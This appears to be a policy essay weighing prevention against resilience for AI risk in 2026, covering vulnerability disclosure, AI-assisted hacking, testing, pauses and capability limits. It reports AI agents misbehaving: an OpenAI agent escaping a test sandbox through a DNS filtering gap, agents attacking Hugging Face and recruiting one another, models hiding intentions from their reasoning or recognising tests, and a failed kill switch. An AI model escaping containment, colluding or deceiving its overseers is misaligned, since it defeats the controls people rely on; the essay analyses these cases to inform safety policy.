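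### Defender-first access to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and withheld it from general release. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing, as Chmura (2026) describes in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. This was an attempt to create and use an adaptation buffer.

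Some defenders used the model very well. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to it, compared with about 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Fasano and colleagues say that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

Fixes came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic estimated that the model had found 23,019 flaws in such software, 6,202 of them serious, according to skybrian's summary (2026, *Project Glasswing*). The company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 that the projects had patched (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches,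 according to the company's report, as quoted on longform.social.

Little had changed by September. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 202 confirmed fixes five months into the programme. Another 2,096 flaws had reached a maintainer but had no confirmed fix, and roughly nine in ten of the findings had not reached a maintainer.

These numbers can be used to redo the patching example for the people who write the fixes. About 9% of the reported flaws had a confirmed fix. At that pace, maintainers would need about 38 months to fix half of them if all the reports went out on the first day, or about 19 months if the average report was two and a half months old. Between 80% and 90% of flaws would still be unfixed six months after being reported. The real situation is probably better, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix and maintainers presumably deal with the worst flaws first.

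Glasswing supports the case for resilience where a defender has skilled staff and controls its own updates, as Mozilla does. But it also suggests that a buffer alone is not enough, because finding flaws got much faster and fixing them did not keep up. Anthropic says the bottleneck is a shortage of people to check, report and repair flaws. A fix also protects nobody until users install it, and the programmer jyn considers getting them to do so the hard part that remains.

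Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 applied the same idea over a much shorter period. The company gave selected security partners access first and planned to hold the weights back for two weeks. At the pace Verizon measured, organisations would patch only about one system in six in that time. Z.ai had a serious argument for publishing the weights, though. Baptista and Chen report that it said small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools too. This would help the volunteers who had to wait for Anthropic's reports, provided they have time to use the tools.

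### The PHP flaws of October

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before websites could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

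Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). This counts in favour of resilience, because defenders found the flaws first, fixed them quickly, and accepted some disruption to limit the harm. But the leak nearly removed their head start, and since most of the web runs on a single language, one flaw can expose many sites at once. Five days without reports of mass exploitation is also little evidence of how websites that were slow to update will fare.

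The PHP disclosure was one of several critical ones in what some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites a report that emergency security teams were under strain and takes the strain as a sign that the system was working. That's a fair reading of one difficult month, but if such months became normal, the same strain would mean that defenders had run out of capacity.

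### The rise in attacks

Governments had some warning. In June, leaders of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, said AI was months away from dramatically accelerating cyber threats (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

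Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, 2026, *Double Trouble*). The daily rate was more than seven times as high. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a count of reports can't show how many. The count can also rise because one flaw affects many companies at once, or because companies become quicker to report.

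The rise began within weeks of the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights, which fits the buffer idea well. This timing doesn't prove that open-weight models caused the rise. Some attackers used resold access to closed models, and for them the lag was close to zero.

The rise counts against the claim that society used the buffer well, because the warning was accurate and many organisations were still unprepared. But the British agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that familiar defences still work against AI-assisted attackers. As with Slammer and WannaCry, the defences were known, but many organisations had not put them in place.

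### The weaknesses in cryptography

In early December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) named no algorithms and withheld the methods. The companies had told the US government first and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

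Replacements already exist because cryptographers spent years preparing for quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption. The US standards agency published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses don't affect them. This is probably the best recent example of the general preparation that Wildavsky recommended, since a defence built against one danger also helps against another that few people had expected.

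It is still unclear whether organisations will switch in time. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, which could be almost seven months after the announcement. Both are wealthy and technically skilled, so a small bank or a maker of door locks will usually take longer. Open-weight models have been about five months behind publicly released closed ones. They should take longer to match the models that found the weaknesses, which were still unreleased, but two companies made such discoveries independently, so a third could too.

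Switching also does not protect information that somebody has already copied. An attacker who recorded encrypted messages in 2024 can keep them and decrypt them once a method becomes available. For information that must stay secret for decades, such as medical records or the names of informants, it may already be too late to prevent some of the harm.

### Faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

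The effect on the buffer depends on whether other developers speed up too. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026, or eight points on its general capability index. If everyone progressed twice as fast and the gap stayed at eight points, the lag would shrink to two months. If only the leading companies sped up, they would reach each new capability earlier while open-weight developers kept to their old schedule, so the buffer would grow. AISI's finding that the gap in cybersecurity has broadly held suggests that open-weight developers have sped up too, but by less than the leading companies.

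Faster progress makes a five-month buffer harder to use, even if its length stays the same, because more new capabilities arrive in those five months. For example, a hospital that can cope with one urgent change a year may not be able to cope with four.

Defenders get the same tools, but these help with some parts of their work more than others. Suppose it takes two weeks to find a flaw, six weeks to write and test a fix, and eight weeks for most users to install it. If AI halves the time for finding and fixing, the total falls from 16 weeks to 12. If the buffer halves over the same period, defenders lose more than they gain. They would also have to speed up installation, for example by using automatic updates or replacing equipment that can't accept them. Automatic updates are risky too, because a faulty one reaches everybody at once.

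### Danger from inside the developer

An adaptation buffer gives people time to prepare before outsiders obtain a capability. It gives them no time against a developer's own misaligned system, which has the capability as soon as the developer trains it. Toner explicitly limits her argument to the misuse of powerful tools, which societies have long experience of adapting to. She is much less confident that adaptation would work against machines more capable than people.

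Hugging Face had no chance to study OpenAI's model or prepare for it before OpenAI's agents attacked in July. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that had already spread, to help defend itself. General security work done during an earlier buffer can therefore still limit the damage, but only against methods that defenders have already learned to stop.

Keeping a model private for longer gives defenders more time against criminals, but it does not reduce the danger from the model's use inside the company. It may even prolong that danger, because the developer's staff can keep using the most capable system while few outsiders can examine it. Lawfare similarly criticises government reviews that focus on deployment, since some of the most serious future risks may come from how companies use their models internally. Safeguards against those risks have to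 be working before training and testing begin.

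## Whether AI can be controlled at the source, and at what cost

Downstream defences often arrive late, but prevention may not work any better. Its supporters have to show that their measures reduce the danger, that the downsides are acceptable, and that somebody would notice if the measures failed. Developers can train a model to behave as intended and test it before release. Governments can limit who may build or obtain powerful models. Developers or governments can also choose to slow development. Some of these measures work much better than others, so each needs its own evidence.

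### Alignment training

Alignment training would make later defences unnecessary only if it produced a model that behaves as intended in situations its training never covered, including when nobody is watching. The model would also have to be extremely reliable. If a developer's agents carry out ten million tasks a day and behave properly in 99.999% of them, they still fail 100 times a day. Most of those failures would be trivial, but the developer would need another defence to catch the serious ones.

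Training does not meet that standard for the most capable models. In August 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, its newer models would also still take harmful actions, though less often than Mythos 5.

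In September, an agent at OpenAI escaped a test environment even though, according to OpenAI, training already penalised this kind of escape. The agent was supposed to look up information in the environment, which restricted its internet access. It tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. Then it found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot outside. Nobody knows how many other attempts the penalty prevented.

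That failure was easy to see because a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes. But alignment training could also fail in a way that looks like success, because a model might learn to keep its real intentions out of its written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2026) that the company had designed its training to minimise this risk. To find out whether a model has learned to do this anyway, a developer needs checks that it has never used in training.

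The burden of this kind of prevention seems bearable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Alignment research also restricts nobody outside the company, and customers want models that follow their instructions. The main objection to relying on it is that it doesn't yet work well enough.

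### Testing before release

A test is useful only if it reveals a danger before the public is exposed to it and somebody can stop the release if the result is bad. Current tests are better at revealing what a model can do than how it will behave. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI tightened its monitoring of Astra and slowed the release.

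OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some of its own staff access to a model built for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. Resilience is supposed to work this way, with people learning from a small failure before it can become a large one, but in this case the learning happened inside the company that developed the model.

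Even a perfect score proves less than it seems to. If testers run a model *n* times and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about

3 / *n*

A model that completes 1,000 test runs without a failure could still fail as often as three times in every 1,000 tasks. Showing that it fails less than once in a million tasks would take about three million test runs without a failure. Both figures assume that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. The second assumption is doubtful for models that can recognise a test.

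Developers still decide what happens after a bad result. Axios reported in August that the federal government's review process was voluntary and that its details were not public. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and for the government to be able to block models that fail, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

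The sign of failed testing is that a model in use does something its test report gave no reason to expect. People will notice this only if someone keeps comparing the reports with later incidents.

### Limits on who may build or obtain models

Nonproliferation would have to keep a dangerous capability away from the people likely to misuse it until defences are ready. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments can't do this for long. They argued this most fully in a May 2026 exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson.

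Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised their original essay and agreed that AI's economic effects looked normal so far. But he asked what would happen if they were wrong. If AI systems start building better AI systems, earlier technologies become a poor guide. Cars changed the world, he wrote, but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". He concluded that an abnormal technology would force governments to take "extraordinary" measures, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

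In their reply, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson never defined "extraordinary". They propose three marks of such an intervention:

- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect rather than harm that has occurred.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

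The more extraordinary a measure is, the stronger its justification should be. Kapoor and Narayanan regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention and export controls on chips as a modest one. Requiring government approval for every new model would be much more extraordinary, particularly if investing in resilience could address the same danger.

They also argue that strict limits on AI wouldn't last. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has been enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The main techniques are public, and rivals can match a leading model within months, so any limit would steadily weaken. To maintain the limit, a government might have to restrict open-weight models, then paid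 access to closed ones, and eventually what researchers may publish or where they may work.

Such a regime would give a great deal of power to a few approved companies and the officials who approve them. It would also have a single point of failure, since one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat it. If governments had relied on the regime instead of building other defences, the danger would have grown in the meantime, as it did behind levees, and the failure would do more damage.

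Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors to let investigators read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and policy changes later undid most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

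The restrictions did some harm even after they ended. To comply with the export rules, companies had built deliberately weak encryption into their products. In 2015, about 15 years after the government relaxed the rules, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using it.

Attempts to restrict encryption are a good warning about restricting a technology with many legitimate uses, but encryption mainly protects its users, and no encryption program has ever broken into another company's systems while its developer was testing it. The nuclear precedent is also more favourable to nonproliferation than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. Several countries got around the controls, but the controls probably still helped to prevent a much worse outcome.

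Imperfect limits could help with AI too, because few companies train the strongest models. Amodei says the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A rule for a handful of American developers could therefore delay the most dangerous capabilities by some months, but couldn't keep them scarce for decades. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run by giving defenders more time. Their main disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation is over whether to rely on restrictions after that.

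Kapoor and Narayanan's second mark of an extraordinary policy also applies much better to misuse than to misalignment. A ban on a useful model punishes its developer for what criminals might do with it. But when a developer's own agents break into another company, the developer is directly responsible. A law requiring safer testing would hardly be extraordinary by their definition, because it would restrict the people responsible, respond to harm that has already happened and go through Congress.

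Failures of nonproliferation are usually easy to spot, because anyone can test what a downloadable model can do. A stolen model or a secret government project could go unnoticed for much longer. Limits on open-weight models also face strong opposition. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter supporting these models, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The letter argues that closed models can also be breached or misused, and can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

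### Pauses and speed limits

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. Pacing would help only if it provided extra time and developers used that time to reduce the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that early calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. The models of 2023 were too weak to reveal much about deception or loss of control. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

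OpenAI's two pauses show what a few weeks can achieve. In the first, which it announced on 18 August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The second pause followed the September escape and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one with more alignment measures.

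Detection became much faster. In July OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but in September a person received a warning within about 18 minutes. The kill switch still failed in September, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company was training its leading models without live internet access and could halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The pauses therefore seem to have improved containment, but there is much less evidence that they improved the models' behavior.

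Later, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had helped the company fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

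Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. This changes little at today's pace, because staff can keep working with older models in the meantime, but a fixed wait matters more as development speeds up. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations of models a year, however capable they become. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. The rule mainly guards against a future in which AI systems improve their successors faster than people can check them.

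Amodei recommended a delay of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the gap to pressure from investors and rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem, which is that every developer might prefer that all of them slow down, but one that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Anthropic's shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors didn't obviously object to the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence.

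For this reason, many people in the industry want governments involved. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a July statement that did not ask for an immediate slowdown but asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slower one. A slowdown can benefit the leading company by keeping its rivals from catching up.

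A pause has clearly failed if the same kind of incident happens again after work resumes. It can fail less visibly if the company spends the time on other things, or if a less careful rival takes the lead. In an August post on X, reported by Axios, Helen Toner argued that pacing should give developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however many days that takes. On that view, a company should publish the evidence it needs before restarting, so outsiders can see whether it waited long enough.

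### A yardstick for agreed limits

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more formal system on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits would change over time. The system needs a measure of capability that every company can report and that is hard to manipulate.

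Pachocki suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and before reinforcement learning. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of *pᵢ* at each of *N* positions, its loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

and its perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely options. Lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures even though they help competitors judge its progress, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, recounts.

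Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing his company's figures and offering to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) raises three objections to basing a limit on perplexity: perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is especially serious because companies could come to rely more on the riskiest part of training, in which models are rewarded for high scores and, Christiano fears, will learn to cheat.

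Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much such a limit would slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as among the best open-weight models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same holds for closed models, the limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and it could have a smaller effect because developers would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

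### Binding, voluntary and proposed measures

Companies made most of these changes voluntarily and can reverse them at will. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Until those standards exist, it is hard to say what an auditor would have to find before a company stopped anything.

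| Status in early December 2026 | Measures | What happens if a developer ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | California's frontier AI law, the EU's AI Act, US export controls on chips | Regulators or courts can impose penalties |
| Voluntary | The White House accord, federal review before release, the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic's 14-day wait | Bad publicity, and perhaps pressure from staff or officials |
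| Proposed | Mandatory testing with power to block a model, agreed capability limits, legal speed limits on self-improvement | Nothing yet |

The binding rules have gaps. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies the Californian and European laws. The company's processes for assessing severe risks cover models it has released, but cover models it uses internally only in some cases. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test. California's law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. As training becomes more efficient, a threshold based on computing power can therefore miss models the law was meant to cover. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the same problem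 will take longer to arise there.

Congress has a broader bill to consider, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a draft in June, the same week that OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In November Amodei suggested that a law should be based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside companies, limits on the speed of AI self-improvement, and pacing. Anthropic has already given outside evaluators access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety, and welcomes a new hotline between the two countries for reporting incidents.

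Governments may intervene even if these measures remain proposals. The Institute for Law & AI warns that when a government uses legally questionable powers designed for other purposes, the affected company gets no due process. The institute wants legislation to fix this soon. Kapoor and Narayanan's third criterion for an extraordinary intervention is that it bypasses normal lawmaking. By that criterion, a clear law for AI developers would make extraordinary interventions less likely.

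### The cost of being wrong

A government can err by restricting a technology that would have proved manageable, or by allowing the release of one that isn't. The first error delays benefits. Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Restrictions also take tools away from defenders. Lawfare warns that early rules can protect large companies that can afford to comply, which discourages new competitors and their inventions. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures to control it would make its ordinary harms, such as inequality, much worse.

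The second error could be far more expensive. Amodei fears that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His prediction is untested and he sells AI, but it gives a sense of the possible scale.

Suppose a six-week delay costs society $3 billion in lost benefits, and a bad release would cause $300 billion of damage. Let *q* be the chance that the release would be bad and *e* the share of the danger that the delay removes. The delay is worth its cost if

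*q* × *e* × 300 > 3

If the delay removes all the danger, it is worthwhile whenever *q* is above 1%. If it removes only a tenth of the danger, *q* has to be above 10%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why supporters of prevention have to show both that the possible catastrophe is large and that their measure would reduce the danger.

An unnecessary delay is usually easier to reverse than a harmful release. A company can end a six-week delay at any time, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. A closed model falls in between, because its developer can withdraw it but can't undo what people have already done with it. When the evidence is poor, this favours a short delay over an open release.

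That judgement fails in several situations. A patient who dies waiting for a treatment doesn't benefit when the restriction ends. A careful developer that pauses may permanently lose its lead to a careless one, which would make the most advanced AI less safe. If chips and training methods keep improving during a pause, developers may also make a larger jump in capability when it ends, with less time to study the steps in between.

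Restrictions can become permanent too. An agency that approves models may keep that power after the original danger has passed, and the approved companies will have good reason to defend a system that keeps competitors out. If those companies also hold most of the strongest AI, others will find it harder to get the restrictions lifted.

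## How to divide effort between resilience and prevention

A government may accept that downstream defences often arrive late and that controls on developers leak, and still have to decide how much to spend on each. Economists have a simple model for such choices, which starts with the expected loss from a danger:

expected loss = chance of failure × loss if it happens

Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished self-protection, which lowers the chance of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. Having a home's wiring checked is self-protection because it makes a fire less likely, while keeping an extinguisher in the kitchen is self-insurance because it limits the damage.

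Prevention at the source mostly makes harm less likely, while resilience mostly reduces the damage when harm occurs. This division is rough, since an email filter, for example, is a downstream defence that makes a successful attack less likely. The word "prevention" can also mislead, because *Prevention and Precaution* (2025), a survey of economic research, uses it for both reducing the likelihood of harm and reducing the damage.

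Suppose a failure has a 10% chance of causing damage of 100, so the expected loss is 10. Halving the chance reduces the expected loss to 5, and so does halving the damage. A buyer should choose whichever is cheaper.

Now suppose that nobody can recover 80 of the 100. Resilience can only reduce the other 20. Halving those 20 leaves a loss of 90 and an expected loss of 9, whereas halving the chance still brings the expected loss down to 5.

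That comparison flatters prevention by assuming that it works. Let *u* be the share of the loss that nobody can recover, and *s* the chance that a prevention measure succeeds in halving the chance of failure. If it doesn't succeed, it does nothing. Compare it with an equally expensive resilience measure that reliably halves the recoverable part. Resilience leaves (1 + *u*)/2 of the original expected loss, and prevention leaves 1 − *s*/2 on average. Prevention is the better buy when

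*s* > 1 − *u*

Prevention needs only a little more than a 20% chance of working if 80% of the loss would be permanent, but more than a 90% chance if 10% would be.

Much of the disagreement about AI is over the values of *u* and *s*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to survive most failures and learn from them, which implies a low *u*. They also doubt that limits on who may have powerful AI would last, which implies a low *s* for nonproliferation. The AI Futures Project fears a permanent loss of control, which implies a *u* close to one for misalignment.

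### Budgets that ignore each other

Governments usually give prevention and resilience to different departments, which can distort the balance between them. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, imagine an island that floods every other year. It can build dikes, or store food in dry years to eat in flood years. Without dikes, it has to store 100 kilograms of food each dry year to have 100 kilograms in the flood year. Six-foot dikes reduce flooding to once in six years, so storing 20 kilograms each dry year is enough. With 15-foot dikes, the island floods once in 11 years and needs to store only 10 kilograms each dry year.

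Dikes therefore make the food store cheaper. But if the store fully covers the loss, people live as comfortably in a year with a flood as in one without. The department in charge of dikes then sees no benefit in making floods rarer, because the savings go to the department that runs the food store. In Ihori and McGuire's model, a country that fails to coordinate the two departments stops building dikes altogether.

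That result is theoretical and extreme, since real floods do damage that stored food can't repair. But a milder version could easily happen with AI. If one agency compensated every hospital for cyberattacks, an office that oversees AI developers might see few uncompensated victims and cut its testing. Someone needs to review both budgets together and count the money that prevention saves on recovery.

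### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets humanity survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. This definition of resilience is narrower than Marchant and Stevens's, which also covers much of the response layer.

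A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three layers, so the chance of extinction is

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If these are 20%, 10% and 5%, *p* is 0.1%.

Halving any one of the three factors halves *p*. But cutting a factor by five percentage points halves the risk if the factor is *g* and reduces it by only a quarter if it is *c*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people can halve the most times with the money available.

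A factor close to 100% is usually hard to halve. For example, global damage is almost certain once a very large asteroid hits the Earth. It would therefore make sense to spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies, and very little on trying to contain the damage from an impact.

They also recommend spreading a large budget across all three layers, because each layer gets harder to improve as more is spent on it. Suppose the first halving of the risk in any layer costs $1 billion and the second costs $2 billion. Spending $3 billion on one layer would halve the risk twice, leaving a quarter of it, while spreading the money over all three would halve it three times, leaving an eighth. A small budget is sometimes better spent on one layer. If the first halving cost $4 billion in two of the layers, the whole $3 billion should go to the third.

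The method also works for harms short of extinction. For an AI agent running inside an AI company, the three factors could be the chances that it escapes its test environment, that it does serious damage before anyone stops it, and that the damage is permanent.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave out interactions between layers, which can be large. The formula stays correct when one fault weakens several layers, because *g* and *e* are the chances of failure after the earlier layers have failed. But those chances may then be much higher than separate tests of each layer would suggest.

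### Safeguards that fail together

Three independent safeguards that each fail 10% of the time all fail together 0.1% of the time. Now add a shared fault that is present 5% of the time and defeats all three. The chance that they all fail becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

or about 5.1%, roughly 50 times as high. Adding a fourth independent safeguard would barely help, since the figure would still be about 5%. Making the shared fault half as common would cut it to about 2.6%.

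Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied this reasoning to ways of making AI models safe. They checked seven alignment techniques against seven general reasons a technique might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capability or developers' unwillingness to accept a less useful model. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques would fail for the same reasons. The analysis was theoretical and left out monitoring and safety testing, which they consider promising partly because they work so differently from the seven techniques.

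Dung and Mai suggest that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in unusual ways to a more reliable one that fails when the others do. Suppose a company's existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. The company could add a second that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, or one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first. Both safeguards would fail together 5% of the time with the more reliable addition, but only 2% of the time with the less reliable one.

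Many defences against AI now run on AI, which makes shared faults more likely. If a bank uses copies of one model to pay invoices, approve the payments and audit them, hidden text in an invoice that fools one copy will probably fool all three. The agents that attacked Hugging Face persuaded one another to join in, so copies that start out behaving well may not stay independent if they can exchange messages.

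Buying the auditing model from another company helps only if it makes different mistakes, which it may not, because developers use similar data and methods. The bank can check this by planting 1,000 faulty payments. If each model misses 100 of them and their mistakes are independent, about 10 payments should get past both. If 60 get past both, the second model has reduced the failure rate only from 10% to 6%. A fixed limit on daily transfers needs no AI, so it is much more likely to work when the models fail.

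Power grids face a larger version of the problem. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI is becoming essential to running the grid, while AI itself depends on electricity, water and telecommunications. A blackout could therefore disable the AI tools that engineers use to restore power.

A few companies also provide much of the computing and many of the models. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) describes a proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation that the US government protect the AI sector as it protects other critical infrastructure. The group warns that one attack on these shared systems could spread through many industries.

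### Three cases

The table assesses three kinds of AI risk against the five conditions, drawn from past hazards, under which resilience can be the main defence. The entries are judgements based on evidence up to December 2026.

| Condition | AI-assisted hacking by criminals | Misaligned agent inside a developer | Slow loss of human influence over institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society survives each failure | Yes so far | Yes so far, but less certain in future | Each step yes, the total perhaps not |
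| Harm seen and attributed soon | Mostly | Often not | No |
| Defences spread faster than hazard grows | Only in well-run organisations | No | No sign of it |
| Hazard does not act on defenders | Partly | No | Partly |
| Source hard to control | Yes, once model weights are public | No | Yes, because thousands of organisations adopt AI |
| Where most effort should go | Resilience | The source | Early limits on how organisations use AI |

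**AI-assisted hacking by criminals.** Victims can recover from most attacks, for example by restoring files or replacing stolen money, so *u* is fairly low. Limits on models would have to work almost perfectly to be more effective than spending the same amount on defence. They are unlikely to work that well, because open-weight models catch up with closed ones in about five months.

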